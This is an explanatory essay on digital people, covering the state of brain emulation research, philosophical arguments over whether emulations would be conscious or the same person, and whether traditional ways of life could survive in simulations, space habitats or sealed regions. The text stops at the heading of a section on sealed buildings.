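# Welfare and self-determination of digital people, and the preservation of human ways of life in the far future

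## What is a digital person, and which futures are in question?

A digital person is a person whose mind runs as software on a computer. Nobody has made one, but writers on the long-run future expect that digital people may eventually outnumber biological ones. They also expect many people of both kinds to live in environments designed from scratch, such as simulated worlds, space habitats or closed regions of other planets. Some propose these places as refuges for ways of life that would otherwise die out.

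The people of a hypothetical farming village of four hundred want to live as their grandparents did. They plough with horses, keep the feast days of one religion and settle quarrels in a meeting of households. This gets harder every year, because land is expensive and the young leave. The village receives three offers. It could move to a simulated valley, where the fields and weather are computed. It could move to a hollow space habitat with soil, air and water, which spins to press people against its inner wall much as gravity would. Or it could have a region of a planet, big enough to farm, with a border that keeps out outsiders and their goods.

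The habitat and the sealed region change only the villagers' surroundings, while the valley can also replace their bodies and brains. Each offer involves two kinds of people the old village never had to think about. The operator is whoever controls the computers or the life-support machinery, and the villagers cannot eat or breathe (or, in the valley, think) unless the operator keeps them running. The founder is whoever sets up the community and chooses its first rules, and most of the people who ever live under those rules will be born later.

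### Who could live in the valley

A simulated world is a computed environment that supplies its inhabitants' sights, sounds and other sensations and responds to their actions. Three villagers living in the same simulated valley could be in very different situations.

A woman who enters the virtual valley with a headset remains a biological person. She still gets hungry and grows old outside the valley, and she can take the headset off. The heroes of the film *The Matrix* are in roughly her position, since each has a physical body somewhere. The *Digital People FAQ* on Holden Karnofsky's blog, Cold Takes, contrasts them with digital people, who need not have a physical counterpart.

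Her brother has a clinic copy his brain. The copy living in the valley is a brain emulation, software that reproduces the working of a particular brain closely enough to think and act as its owner would. He remembers the old village and chose to leave it. In *Imagining yourself as a digital person (two sketches)*, Karnofsky tells the story of Alice, who goes to such a clinic. The staff anaesthetise her, remove her brain, slice it and scan it, and she wakes on a mountainside without her back pain. She thinks of herself as having moved to another country, but the friend who calls her suspects that she is dead. Every present method of mapping a brain down to its individual connections does destroy it. Would the brother survive, or would the valley gain somebody who merely remembers being him? The answer matters a good deal to the brother. On his blog, Cold Takes, Karnofsky answers "sort of"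 to the question of whether a copy is the same person, and adds that the effects of digital people on the world do not depend on it.

The brother later has a daughter inside the valley. Cold Takes describes how digital parents might make a child whose mind is a hybrid of theirs. No clinic scanned her, and she has no body to go back to. She did not choose the valley, and she knows about other places only through what reaches her there. Designers might also create digital people who are not derived from any human brain and do not much resemble today's humans.

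*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025), a technical survey of the field, distinguishes simulating a brain from emulating it, following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom's 2008 roadmap for whole brain emulation. A simulation produces the same outputs as the brain, given the same inputs and starting conditions, by whatever means. An emulation produces them by carrying out the same internal causal steps, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example is a language model trained on somebody's diary. Suppose the villagers trained one on a grandmother's diary. The model might write just as she wrote. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would most likely invent one, whereas an emulation of her brain would find the memory or say that it was missing.

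### What software makes possible

Discussions of this subject most often start from the account of digital people in Karnofsky's *Digital People Would Be An Even Bigger Deal* (2021). He assumes that digital people would be much like us, conscious and with human rights, and asks what would follow from their being software. Whether they would be conscious is a separate and harder question. He says that much of the piece came from Robin Hanson's *The Age of Em*, which tries to predict a society of brain emulations in detail, though he finds the book overly specific in many places. Six properties separate software people from biological ones.

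- Copying permits one person to become several, each with the same memories up to the moment of the split.
- A change of running speed permits a person to live through more time, or less, than passes outside.
- Pausing permits a life to stop and to resume at any later date, without a gap that the person would notice.
- Saving permits somebody to store the complete state of a mind and to restore it after an accident.
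- Resetting permits an operator to return a simulated world, its inhabitants or both to an earlier saved state, and so to undo whatever has happened since.
- Editing permits changes to a digital person's body, senses or character by changes to the software.

Karnofsky focuses on the ability to copy digital people, change their running speed and reset them. This also makes it possible to save and pause them, because a reset requires a saved state and a pause is a running speed of zero.

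He describes uses of copying that have no biological parallel. A person who wonders whether to take up meditation could have a copy try it for several years and report back. Someone with a difficult problem could make hundreds of copies, let each try a different approach, then keep the most successful copy and duplicate it. A temporary copy might do a day's work and then retire to a pleasant life run at very low speed, which takes little computing power. How these practices would affect the copies' welfare is a separate question.

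Karnofsky thinks digital people might be able to run thousands or even millions of times faster than normal. At a thousand times normal speed, they would experience a year in less than nine hours of outside time. Slowing down is perhaps more interesting for the village. If the valley ran at a thousandth of normal speed, the villagers would live through about five weeks while a century passed outside. They could bring in one harvest while the civilisation that runs their computers changed beyond recognition.

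Resets are most directly relevant to keeping a way of life unchanged. Karnofsky gives the example of a community whose software returns everything, including the people, to an earlier state if a different religion becomes dominant. He calls this disturbing because a dictator could use the same method, but he also notes that it could permanently protect basic rights.

Editing is less certain than the rest. In a footnote to his sketches, Karnofsky points out that changing a digital person's body would be easy, because computers can already produce nearly any visual appearance, while changing a personality might be very hard. Engineers could run, copy, pause and reset an emulation without understanding how it works inside, so they might not know which part to alter to make the person more charming or more content with ploughing.

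### How far brain emulation has come

As of late 2026, only people with headsets could visit the valley. No emulation of a human or mouse brain exists, and whether anyone has properly emulated a fly is disputed.

Most of the recent progress is in connectomes, which are maps of the neurons in a nervous system and where they touch. To make one, researchers fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices some tens of nanometres thick and photograph every slice with an electron microscope. Software then traces each nerve fibre from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. The first connectome of a whole adult fly brain, a female's, came out in 2024 and contains 139,255 neurons and about 50 million synapses, the contacts where neurons pass signals. The largest so far dates from September 2026. According to MRC Laboratory of Molecular Biology's *First complete connectome of male fly central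 nervous system* (2026), it covers 166,700 neurons in the brain and nerve cord of a male fly and took the equivalent of 44 years of human labour.

Zanichelli and colleagues set out how much scientists have mapped, recorded and modelled in five species. The table follows their survey.

| Animal | Wiring mapped | Activity recorded, neuron by neuron | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roundworm (*C. elegans*) | All of it, in about ten datasets | About half the neurons at once | Reproduce basic movement in a simulated body |
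| Fruit fly | Complete maps of the female brain and the male nervous system | Tens of thousands of neurons | Cover the whole brain and predict some feeding and grooming circuits |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brain imaged, corrections under way | About 80% of the brain, too slowly to catch single spikes | Reproduce eye control and swimming against a current |
| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.2% of the brain | About a million neurons, roughly 1% | Pieces of cortex with partly inferred wiring |
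| Human | One cubic millimetre of cortex, 0.00007% of the brain | Tiny patches, in clinical patients | Human-scale runs with much simplified neurons, as tests of the hardware |

The roundworm row suggests that a wiring map is not nearly enough to emulate a brain. The worm has only about 300 neurons, and scientists have had a map of its wiring since 1986. Forty years later, models of the worm reproduce only zigzag crawling and some simple responses to the senses.

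Simulating a brain takes more than a connectome, as the best-known fly model shows. Philip Shiu and colleagues published the model in 2024, and *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault 2026) explains how it works. The connectome becomes a table of numbers in which the entry *A*ᵢⱼ counts the synapses from neuron *j* to neuron *i*, with a minus sign if neuron *j* inhibits its targets. The model sets the strength of that connection to *c* × *A*ᵢⱼ, where *c* is a single constant for the entire brain, which the team found by trial and error. Each neuron adds up its input, leaks some of it away and fires on reaching a threshold that is the same for every neuron. Nobody has measured the true connection strengths and thresholds cell by cell.

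The model is crude, but it gets some things right. When the researchers activate its sugar-sensing neurons, activity spreads to the motor neuron that extends the proboscis, which a real fly does when it encounters something sweet. The model also predicts which neurons in between should take part. The team tested those predictions in living flies by activating those neurons with light, and only some of the predictions were correct, according to *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* ("Can a brain be run from the map of its connections?", 2026) in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука.

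A wiring map leaves out how strong each synapse is, how long a signal takes to cross it, how it changes when the animal learns, and what happens when a chemical such as octopamine spreads through the tissue. These gaps matter even where the map is complete. Zanichelli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Randi and co-workers used light to stimulate neurons in the worm's head and measured how signals travelled between 23,433 pairs of cells. The signals often took routes that the wiring did not predict, because neurons also affect one another through chemicals released outside the synapses.

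In March 2026 a startup, Eon Systems, announced that it had emulated a fly's whole brain and connected it to a simulated body. Its video shows a virtual insect that walks, grooms itself and feeds. Futurism's *Researchers Upload Fly's Brain to Matrix, Let It Control Virtual Body* quotes the company describing the work as the "world's first embodiment of a whole-brain emulation that produces multiple behaviors". The brain in the video is Shiu's model, which has just over 125,000 neurons (Shiu works at Eon and is also an author of the 2025 survey). The new part was the link between the brain and the body, and The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* noted at the time that Eon had not released that link.

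A lifelike video is very weak evidence that a model works like the real animal, judging by an experiment that Tuthill (2026) and three colleagues describe in *The digital sphinx*. They connected a roundworm's wiring to a simulated fly body and trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The result walked very much like a real fly. Worms have no legs, so the realism must have come from the training, and the team calls its creation "biologically meaningless". Eon's fly does use a fly's wiring, and it has about nine tenths as many neurons as the female map, which meets the 2025 survey's threshold for a "whole brain". But it is unclear whether the model behaves as it does for the same reasons as a fly, and the video cannot settle that. Mineault wrote that "we have not uploaded flies" after the release of the male map had set off a wave of amateur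 demonstrations.

Eon told reporters in March that it would emulate a mouse brain, with 70 million neurons, within two years. That looks very optimistic. The next whole brains to be mapped, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*, are those of two small fish. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost of reconstructing one neuron has dropped from about $16,500 for the first worm map to around $100 in recent zebrafish work. Even at $100 per neuron, a mouse brain would cost $7 billion, and mammalian neurons are bigger and harder to trace. Recording neural activity is a worse obstacle, because it has to be done while the brain is working, whereas tissue can be imaged over years. According to the survey, recordings of single cells in mammals will probably stay partial for the foreseeable future. Researchers would therefore have to infer what each neuron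 does from its shape, connections and molecules, which nobody can yet do reliably even in a worm.

Computing power is the smaller obstacle. Cold Takes guessed in 2021 that existing hardware might already be able to run a human emulation if anyone knew what to run. The survey's figures for the mouse give this some support. One current top-end chip is fast enough to run a simplified model of a mouse brain, but it has 288 gigabytes of memory and the model needs one or two terabytes.

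Nobody has a good way to predict when digital people will arrive. Cold Takes says that neuroscience seems nowhere near ready for human emulation, and considers digital people possible in the next few decades only because advanced AI might speed up research of every kind. The fractions in the table also apply only to people copied from brains. Someone who understood well enough what makes a mind skilled, and what gives it moral status, could perhaps build a digital person without scanning anybody, but nobody has that understanding either.

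## Would a simulated person's life matter morally?

Suppose the brother whose brain the clinic copied puts his hand on a hot stove in the simulated valley. The *Digital People FAQ* on Cold Takes describes how, in such a case, his mind receives the pattern of signals that corresponds to a burn and sends back the patterns that make him shout and pull his hand away. Any good emulation of the man would react this way, but that doesn't settle whether he feels pain. If he does, he has moral status, meaning that his interests count for their own sake, and an operator who keeps the stove burning under his hand wrongs him. If he feels nothing, the operator's act may be no worse than damaging a moving picture.

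Philosophers usually call a being conscious if there is something it feels like to be that being. The best-known argument that a brain emulation would be conscious is a thought experiment about replacing a brain bit by bit. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of expert forecasts, lists this argument among the reasons for expecting digital minds.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

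The philosopher David Chalmers gave the argument its standard form in *Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (1995), which defends the principle that two systems with the same fine-grained functional organisation have the same experiences. A system's functional organisation is its pattern of cause and effect. A description of it lists the parts, the states each part can be in, and how each part's next state depends on the other parts and on outside inputs, but not what the parts are made of. "Fine-grained" means detailed enough to determine everything the system would do in any situation. Chalmers thinks the level of single neurons is probably detailed enough for a brain.

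Chalmers begins his argument by supposing that the principle is false and that a silicon brain organised exactly like his own would have no experience.

1. A surgeon could replace one of his neurons with a chip that gives the same outputs for the same inputs, then replace its neighbour, and carry on until no neurons remained.
2. Each replacement would preserve his functional organisation, so his behaviour would never change.
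3. He is conscious at the start and, by assumption, not at the end. Somewhere in between, his experience must either vanish suddenly or fade.
4. If it vanished suddenly, swapping a single neuron could switch off a whole field of experience. Known fundamental laws contain no such jumps.
5. If it faded, there would be a rational, attentive person partway through who was wrong about nearly everything he was experiencing.
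6. Such a person is very implausible, so the silicon brain is probably conscious after all.

Chalmers imagines a person, Joe, who is partway through having his neurons replaced with silicon chips, and puts him at a basketball game. Joe exclaims at the bright red and yellow uniforms, because he says whatever Chalmers would say, but he sees only a tepid pink. He complains of a throbbing headache but feels only the mildest twinge. Experience also fades when people fall asleep, but so do their abilities. Some blind patients insist that they can see, but their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not.

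Chalmers allows that experience could in principle fade by degrees, but he objects to what the middle of the process would be like. *Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026), which sets out his argument in order to answer it, presents it as an induction in which one swap makes a negligible difference, so all of them together make none. That is a weaker argument, because the same reasoning would imply that a heap of sand remains a heap down to the last grain.

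Karnofsky's short version of the argument, on Cold Takes, is that he would not notice his thoughts growing dimmer as devices replaced his neurons. Noticing could change what he said, but nothing he says can change, because the devices send the same signals as the neurons did. A critic can agree with all of this and still hold that Karnofsky's experience dims unnoticed, so the argument depends mostly on Chalmers's claim that Joe is implausible.

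In his other argument, Karnofsky imagines asking a finished copy of himself whether it is conscious. The copy insists that it is, even after he shows it the computer on which it runs, and he doubts that any argument could change its mind. He sees no rational basis for disagreeing with a reasoner just like him who has the same facts. But a faithful copy would insist that it was conscious whether or not it was, because it would say whatever he would say. Karnofsky has a better argument, which is that a pattern of information processing causes him to say he is conscious, and the copy has the same pattern. To reject this, a critic must accept one of two uncomfortable but not absurd views, either that experience plays no part in what people say about it, or that it plays a part in brains while something else does the same job in the copy.

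If the fading argument works, the digital villager has some experience, but it might not match what he says. He might be miserable at a feast he says he enjoys. Chalmers has a separate argument against this kind of mismatch. He supposes that his silicon copy sees blue where he sees red, and imagines being turned into the copy in ten equal steps. Ten unnoticeable changes cannot lead from red to blue, so two neighbouring brains in the series must have noticeably different experiences, though they differ in only a tenth of their parts. He then imagines installing the silicon version of that tenth beside the matching neurons, with a switch between them. Each flip changes the colour he sees when he looks at an apple, but his functional organisation stays the same, so he never remarks on the change or even pauses. Chalmers finds this harder to believe than the case of Joe. He adds that anyone who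 accepts it loses the usual reason for thinking that our own colour experiences aren't constantly switching as the molecules in our neurons change.

### Objections from biology and hardware

The neuron-replacement argument depends on a device that would behave like a neuron in every situation, and some philosophers doubt that anything except a neuron could do so. The neuroscientist Anil Seth collects their reasons in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025). Rosa Cao's example is nitric oxide, a signalling molecule that diffuses through cell membranes, so a replacement would have to detect it in more places than is feasible. Some neurons also seem to fire partly to protect themselves from damaging products of their own metabolism, which ties their signals to their chemistry. Peter Godfrey-Smith argues that replacing living parts with non-living ones would inevitably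 change how the whole system behaves. If behaviour changes, the argument no longer gives us a reason to think that consciousness stays the same.

Chalmers anticipated this. If silicon cannot do a neuron's job, then no silicon brain shares a human brain's functional organisation, and Chalmers's principle only concerns systems that do. Mogensen likewise notes in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is consistent with only neurons, glia and the like being able to realise the organisation that consciousness requires. The principle survives, but it cannot show that the brother in the valley is conscious unless his software has that organisation.

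Software could compute the nitric oxide along with the neurons, but only approximately, and nobody knows how close the approximation would have to be. *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo et al., 2025), a survey of people who work on preserving the dead for possible revival, mentions an experiment that gives some idea of what neurons tolerate. Researchers cut whole branches off neurons in the visual cortex, destroying thousands of synapses, and the cells went on responding to much the same orientations as before. Requiring an exact match would also be odd, since nobody's brain works exactly as it did yesterday. Still, the poor performance of the roundworm models suggests that neuroscientists do not yet know which details they can leave out.

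If the match is good enough, must experience survive? In a passage that Chalmers quotes, the philosopher John Searle imagines going blind as silicon chips replace parts of his brain. He wants to cry out that he can see nothing, but hears his own voice calmly reporting a red object. Chalmers replies that such a brain could not produce the horrified thoughts, because the remaining neurons are doing just what they would have done anyway, and Searle surely does not mean that the chips are horrified. This reply seems right, and critics would do better to say that the patient loses experience without noticing.

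Several do say so. Ned Block, whom Seth cites, thinks the argument begs the question, because if consciousness depends on biological material, then replacing that material would of course affect it. Schwitzgebel (2010), in *Chalmers's Fading/Dancing Qualia and Self-Knowledge*, argues that introspection could easily miss a real change in experience if the signals reaching the front of the brain stayed the same. Relying on Joe is also awkward, because a sceptic who already disbelieves what the all-silicon man says about his feelings may not trust a man who is half silicon either. Chalmers can answer that Joe is conscious and rational, and that such people are generally right about their experiences, but nobody has ever met such a person with half his brain replaced.

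Chalmers says that opponents can keep their view if they accept more implausible consequences than they expected, but he never claimed to have a proof. Somebody who is undecided would find those consequences hard to accept, though a person with independent reasons for thinking that consciousness requires living tissue could reasonably accept them.

Searle's more famous objection is that simulating a thing does not produce it. A computer simulation of a storm, for example, doesn't make anything wet. A commenter on *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* gives the standard reply that a simulated calculator really does add. Seth accepts that a simulation of a computation is itself a computation, but he denies that consciousness has been shown to be one. The storm comparison therefore settles very little, because the dispute is over whether consciousness is something a simulation can produce,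 like adding, or something it can't, like rain. The reply that simulated rain would feel wet to a simulated villager doesn't help, because it assumes that the villager can feel.

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed with colleagues, gives a specific reason to doubt that a person emulated on an ordinary computer would be conscious. According to the theory, consciousness depends on how far the physical parts of a system constrain one another as a whole, beyond what they do separately. Seth notes that this depends on cause-effect structure, not functional organisation. Running a different program does not rewire a computer's transistors, and each transistor directly affects only a few others. On this theory, an ordinary computer would therefore not gain a person's experience by running their emulation, however accurately it reproduced their behaviour.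 Hardware whose physical parts influenced one another as neurons do might be conscious.

In the short version of his argument, Karnofsky imagines that every neuron in his head has been replaced by a separate device. He then takes the devices out, feeds them signals directly and calls the result a simulation running on a computer. But in an ordinary computer, a much smaller number of processors take turns simulating all the neurons. Karnofsky's short version passes over this difference, but Chalmers addresses it. He imagines tiny people standing in for the neurons and gradually taking over one another's tasks, using written records, until one of them does everything. He argues that if the causal organisation survives this, so does experience. A defender of integrated information theory would say that the relevant physical structure has gone, and would accept that somebody could talk and reason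 normally with no inner life.

Seth himself holds a form of biological naturalism, the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. He thinks brains work by predicting the causes of their sensory signals, including signals from inside the body, and that emotions are closely tied to keeping the body alive. Even single cells keep themselves alive by continually rebuilding themselves, whereas a computer does not produce its own parts. The valley could give the brother a computed metabolism, but on this view that would no more make him alive than computed rain would make him wet. Seth does not insist that conscious beings must be carbon-based, and he thinks a machine that was in some relevant sense alive might be conscious.

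Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, supports a biological view of consciousness but thinks prediction is the wrong foundation for it. A male funnel-web spider could avoid surprises for decades by staying in his den, but he has to leave to mate. Godfrey-Smith concludes that action does not exist to make the senses predictable. Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses might not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence*, another reply to Seth, goes further, expressing doubt that anyone can set convincing limits on what a conscious being could be made of.

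In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, Schwitzgebel describes a version of biological naturalism which holds that consciousness requires some functional or behavioural sophistication that computers cannot reach. A working emulation of the brother would be strong evidence against that version, since it would do everything the original brother did. A biological naturalist would then have to say that the right material matters even when its absence makes no difference to what anyone does or says. That position is coherent, but it is hard to see what could count as evidence for it.

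Whether an accurate emulation of a person would be conscious depends on which theory of consciousness is right. *From cacophony to hierarchy*, by Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), sorts these theories by the level of description that each treats as critical, from behaviour and computation through physical causal structure to the organism and its relation to its surroundings. An accurate emulation would meet the conditions at the first two levels almost by definition but might fail at all the others. Chandaria and colleagues estimate the probability that present-day language models are conscious at anywhere from below 0.01 to about 0.8, depending on the assumptions, though they caution against reading this as a measured range. The case for consciousness is much stronger for an emulation than for a language model, because an emulation copies the inner workings of a being known to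 be conscious. It seems unjustified to be confident that an accurate emulation would not be conscious, or that one running on ordinary hardware would be.

### What gives a being moral status?

In *Reality+* (2022), Chalmers holds that torturing simulated people would be monstrous if they were conscious, because their suffering would be as real as anyone's. To show that consciousness is what matters, he imagines a runaway trolley that will kill either one conscious person or several "zombies", beings that act like people but feel nothing. Most of us would save the person. He then considers a being that sees and thinks but never feels pleasure or pain. He argues that killing it for a trivial convenience would still be wrong, so consciousness gives moral status even without the capacity to suffer. If he is right, an operator could not remove the villagers' moral status by editing out their pain.

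*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. Its first premise is that if two beings deserve different degrees of moral consideration, some relevant difference between them must explain it. Its second is that there could be artificial beings that do not differ from humans in any relevant respect. Such beings would deserve similar consideration. The argument is valid, and the first premise is hard to deny. But people who think that consciousness requires living tissue, and that moral status requires consciousness, will say that being software is a relevant difference.

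Moral status may not depend only on consciousness, however. Schwitzgebel and Sinnott-Armstrong note in a review essay that some philosophers deny that consciousness is necessary for moral status, and that others think it is neither necessary nor sufficient. One rival view is that a being has moral status if it has desires, which events can satisfy or frustrate. Another is that agency, the ability to form plans and act for reasons, is enough. The brother wants his daughter to inherit the farm and works towards it. If a desire is whatever state plays the right role in producing behaviour, his emulation has this desire whether or not it feels anything. Cold Takes makes the related point that digital people without consciousness would still believe they were conscious and could found communities to preserve the values they care about.

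The desire view has some appeal because breaking a promise to a dead man seems to wrong him, although he will never feel it. The comparison is imperfect, since he was once conscious. One objection is that a chess program acts to protect its queen, yet nobody owes it anything. Defenders can require richer desires, such as considered wishes about the course of one's own life, which the brother has in plenty and a chess program lacks. But if nothing is ever good or bad from the brother's point of view, it is hard to say for whose sake anyone should respect his wishes. This makes consciousness the more convincing ground for moral concern, but not by enough that an operator could safely ignore everything unconscious villagers wanted.

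### Acting under doubt

*Ethics of brain emulations* (Sandberg, 2014) proposes a principle of analogy for judging how people should treat virtual animals. Sandberg told Gizmodo that it might be best to assume an emulation could have the same mental processes as whatever it emulates. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, he gives the example that if pinching a mouse's tail is cruel, pinching the simulated tail of an emulated mouse involves the same cruel impulse. He expects no agreement on whether software can suffer and no easy way to prove it, so he recommends a "better safe than sorry" approach.

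The principle is easy to apply to the brother, since we know how to treat his original. It is harder to apply to his daughter, who never had an original, though her mind works like those of her parents, who did. For digital people whom designers invent from scratch, there may be no suitable comparison. Early emulations will also probably be faulty, and a damaged copy could suffer in ways that its healthy original never has.

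Chandaria and colleagues describe the harm that could come from misjudging whether a machine is conscious. People who wrongly believe that it is may divert resources to it from humans and animals who can suffer, and may give it protections that make it harder to monitor. People who wrongly deny that it is may delete or punish conscious beings that have no legal protection. Software can be copied and run fast, so the suffering could be on an enormous scale.

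The harm done by a mistake depends a good deal on what the inhabitant is asking for. The operator gives up almost nothing by not torturing the villagers, so even a modest chance that they are conscious is reason enough not to. Running the valley for ten thousand years requires a better case, because the computers could otherwise support people who are certainly conscious. Uploading makes overconfidence far more dangerous, because the scan would destroy the villagers' brains. If emulations feel nothing, villagers who moved to the valley would have killed themselves and left behind only unconscious simulations.

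### Is the upload the same person?

Even if the brother's emulation is conscious, the brother himself may not have survived. McKenzie and colleagues put a version of this question to practitioners of biostasis, which includes freezing bodies and fixing brains with chemicals. Of the 46 people they invited between April and June 2025, 22 replied. The team asked them to imagine being revived through the best possible emulation, run on brain-like hardware if necessary.

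Sixteen of the 22 respondents (73%) at least leaned towards expecting that it would be genuine revival with continuity of experience, including 13 who mostly or fully expected this. Five (23%) at least leaned against, four of them mostly or fully, and one was unsure. The team recruited this tiny sample through a biostasis conference and team members' own contacts, so it probably overstates how many people would agree. The same article cites a survey that asked philosophers about a teletransporter, which destroys a body and builds a duplicate elsewhere. In that survey, 40.1% called this death and 35.2% called it survival.

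One respondent remarked that a faithful emulation of someone enthusiastic about uploading would, by definition, be enthusiastic too. Asking the brother in the valley whether he survived is therefore pointless, because if his original expected to survive, he would sincerely say yes even if his original were dead.

The question therefore matters for consent, because somebody who agrees to a destructive scan needs to know whether he will survive as the upload or die and leave it behind, and nobody can tell him. He also cannot be sure that the upload would feel anything. In *J. Phil. Critique of Ems*, Robin Hanson discusses a philosophical paper which objects that uploading cannot make anyone immortal if uploads are not conscious, and that nobody knows much about which things are conscious. A clinic could reasonably let an adult take both risks, as surgeons let patients choose dangerous operations,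 provided that it told him how divided opinion is and did not describe the procedure as a move to another country. McKenzie and colleagues point out that believing you would survive can also make uploading more frightening, because you would then expect to be running on somebody else's operating system yourself.

The man who wakes up in the valley also has a stake in whether he is the same person as his original. If he is, he chose to be there. If he is someone new, he remembers signing the clinic's form but did not sign it, and he has no more consented to life in the valley than his daughter has.

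## Could a human way of life be kept up in a simulation, a space habitat or a sealed region?

A way of life is a set of shared practices, beliefs, skills and institutions that a community passes on to new members. It can therefore die out while everyone in the community lives and prospers. A man considering being uploaded may want to know whether he would survive, while his mother may care more about whether anyone will still be ploughing with horses in two hundred years.

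### What a way of life needs in order to last

The village needs enough people to avoid marriages between cousins and to pass on skills such as shoeing a horse or leading a funeral. The meeting of households must settle quarrels in a way that the losers accept. Good and bad work must have different results, or an apprentice cannot tell which ploughman to copy. The villagers also need some control over which technologies come in, since a single tractor could put the harness-maker out of work and end the shared ploughing days.

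The anthropologist Joseph Henrich proposed a model in 2004 of how population affects skill. Each learner tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most of the copies are worse than the original, but a few are lucky improvements. With *N* learners, average skill changes in each generation by

−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*)

where α measures how far a typical copy falls short and β measures how much the copies vary. Skill grows if *N* is above e^(α/β − 0.577) and decays if it is below. If α were seven times β, the threshold would be about 600 people, so a village of 400 would slowly lose its hardest crafts and a village of 1,000 would keep them.

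Henrich used the model to explain why the people of Tasmania, whom rising seas had cut off from the mainland, apparently gave up bone tools and fishing. Krist Vaesen and three co-authors replied in 2016 that the archaeological record does not support the model's link between population and skill. Nobody has measured α or β for horse farming, and literate villagers could leave manuals. Still, isolation carries a risk whatever the details of the model, because a sealed village that forgets how to make a wheel can't ask its neighbours.

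### Judging each technology

The Amish, Christian communities in North America that live without much modern machinery, are the best living example of a group that controls which technologies it uses. According to *Why We Need Amistics for AI* in The New Atlantis, they judge everything from roller skates to internal combustion engines against the Ordnung, their rule of life, instead of accepting new technology by default. Communities interpret the rule differently. Many Amish workshops run their tools on compressed air from a diesel engine, so they have power without connecting to the electric grid.

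The essay takes the word "Amistics" from Neal Stephenson's novel *Seveneves*, whose characters use it to mean a culture's choices about which technologies to live with. The characters think every culture makes such choices, often without realising it. The Amish are unusual in making them consciously.

A border or a list of permitted tools could easily preserve the tools the Amish use but end their practice of deciding together which new ones to allow. Suppose the founder of a sealed region bans everything invented after 1850. The villagers keep their horses, but they no longer meet to argue about what to allow. When one of them invents a better seed drill, they will have no experience of deciding whether it suits them. If the villagers want to live as the Amish do, the border should slow the arrival of new technologies and let them judge each one.

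The Amish also show that a community can keep itself distinct without a sealed border, as they have done for about three centuries. They sell to their neighbours and use hospitals, and their young people decide as adults whether to be baptised. Their way of life has changed a good deal, and in the largest settlements most households no longer live by farming, partly because land is so expensive. It is not clear that the Amish could do without the larger society, which provides their doctors and buys their furniture.

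### How much room is there in a space habitat?

Most designs for large space habitats derive from the work of the physicist Gerard O'Neill. In *The Colonization of Space* (1974), he claimed that people could build pleasant, self-sufficient homes in space within two decades. Half a century later, no one has built such a home, and the seven people who usually live on the International Space Station depend on food shipped from Earth.

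O'Neill's habitats are pairs of cylinders that spin in opposite directions. A cylinder must turn once every 2π√(*r*/*g*) seconds to imitate Earth's gravity *g* at radius *r*. A larger radius allows slower rotation, which matters because fast rotation makes people dizzy. The table shows the four sizes that the Space Studies Institute lists, and adds the ring that a NASA summer study favoured in 1975, as the National Space Society's *Stanford Torus Space Settlement* describes it.

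| Design | Length | Radius | Time per turn | Population |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 1 km | 100 m | 21 s | 10,000 |
| Model 2 | 3.2 km | 320 m | 36 s | 100,000 to 200,000 |
| Model 3 | 10 km | 1 km | 63 s | About 800,000 in each cylinder |
| Model 4 | 32 km | 3.2 km | 114 s | Several million |
| Stanford torus | Ring | About 800 m | 60 s | 10,000 |

These population figures are for people living in towns. Inside the cylinders, strips of land alternate with strips of window, and in the largest design the crops grow in separate modules on a ring around the end. The National Space Society puts the land inside a pair of Model 4 cylinders at about 500 square miles. That is roughly the area of both cylinders' curved walls, including the windows, so if the strips are equally wide, only about half of that area is land.

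Horse farming takes up far more room. If each villager needs two hectares, including pasture and feed for the horses, a village of 1,000 needs 20 square kilometres. A Model 2 pair, though meant for at least 100,000 townspeople, has only about 6 square kilometres and could not hold the village. A Model 3 pair would have room for about 3,000 villagers and a Model 4 pair for about 32,000. Better yields under controlled sunlight might double or triple these populations, but the villagers would still need one of the most extravagant habitats anyone has designed.

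Long cylinders also have an engineering problem, because a long spinning object tends to start tumbling end over end. The designers of Kalpana One, a later habitat, had to shorten it to keep it stable, which reduced its planned population to 3,000.

### How many people are enough?

Published estimates of the smallest population that could survive a voyage of many generations differ by a factor of about 400. The anthropologist John Moore suggested about 160 people in 2002. Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi simulated a voyage of 6,300 years in 2018 and concluded that 98 could be enough. In 2014 the anthropologist Cameron Smith estimated that a much shorter voyage of five generations would need between 14,000 and 44,000 people, with 40,000 as a safe choice.

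Much of the difference comes from their assumptions about what would go wrong and how far the travellers would cooperate. Smith allowed for at least one severe catastrophe on the way. Marin and Beluffi's crew of 98 survives by following rules about how many children to have and how closely related the parents may be. The villagers could perhaps obey such rules, but courtship and marriage are a large part of any way of life, so having a committee approve every match would change theirs. Frozen sperm and embryos could reduce the number of people needed for genetic diversity with less interference.

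A settlement needs enough people to do its work, as well as enough genetic diversity. In 2020 Jean-Marc Salotti calculated that it would take at least 110 settlers on Mars to do all the work of staying alive in the hours available. His calculation covers only survival, so a village that also wants priests, fiddlers and a midwife would need spare hours for their work.

A population of 1,000 is well above the lower estimates but far below Smith's. By the land figures above, even the largest of O'Neill's designs would hold fewer horse farmers than Smith considers safe. Several habitats could solve this by exchanging young people, as Amish communities do when members marry across districts.

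### What happened in sealed buildings

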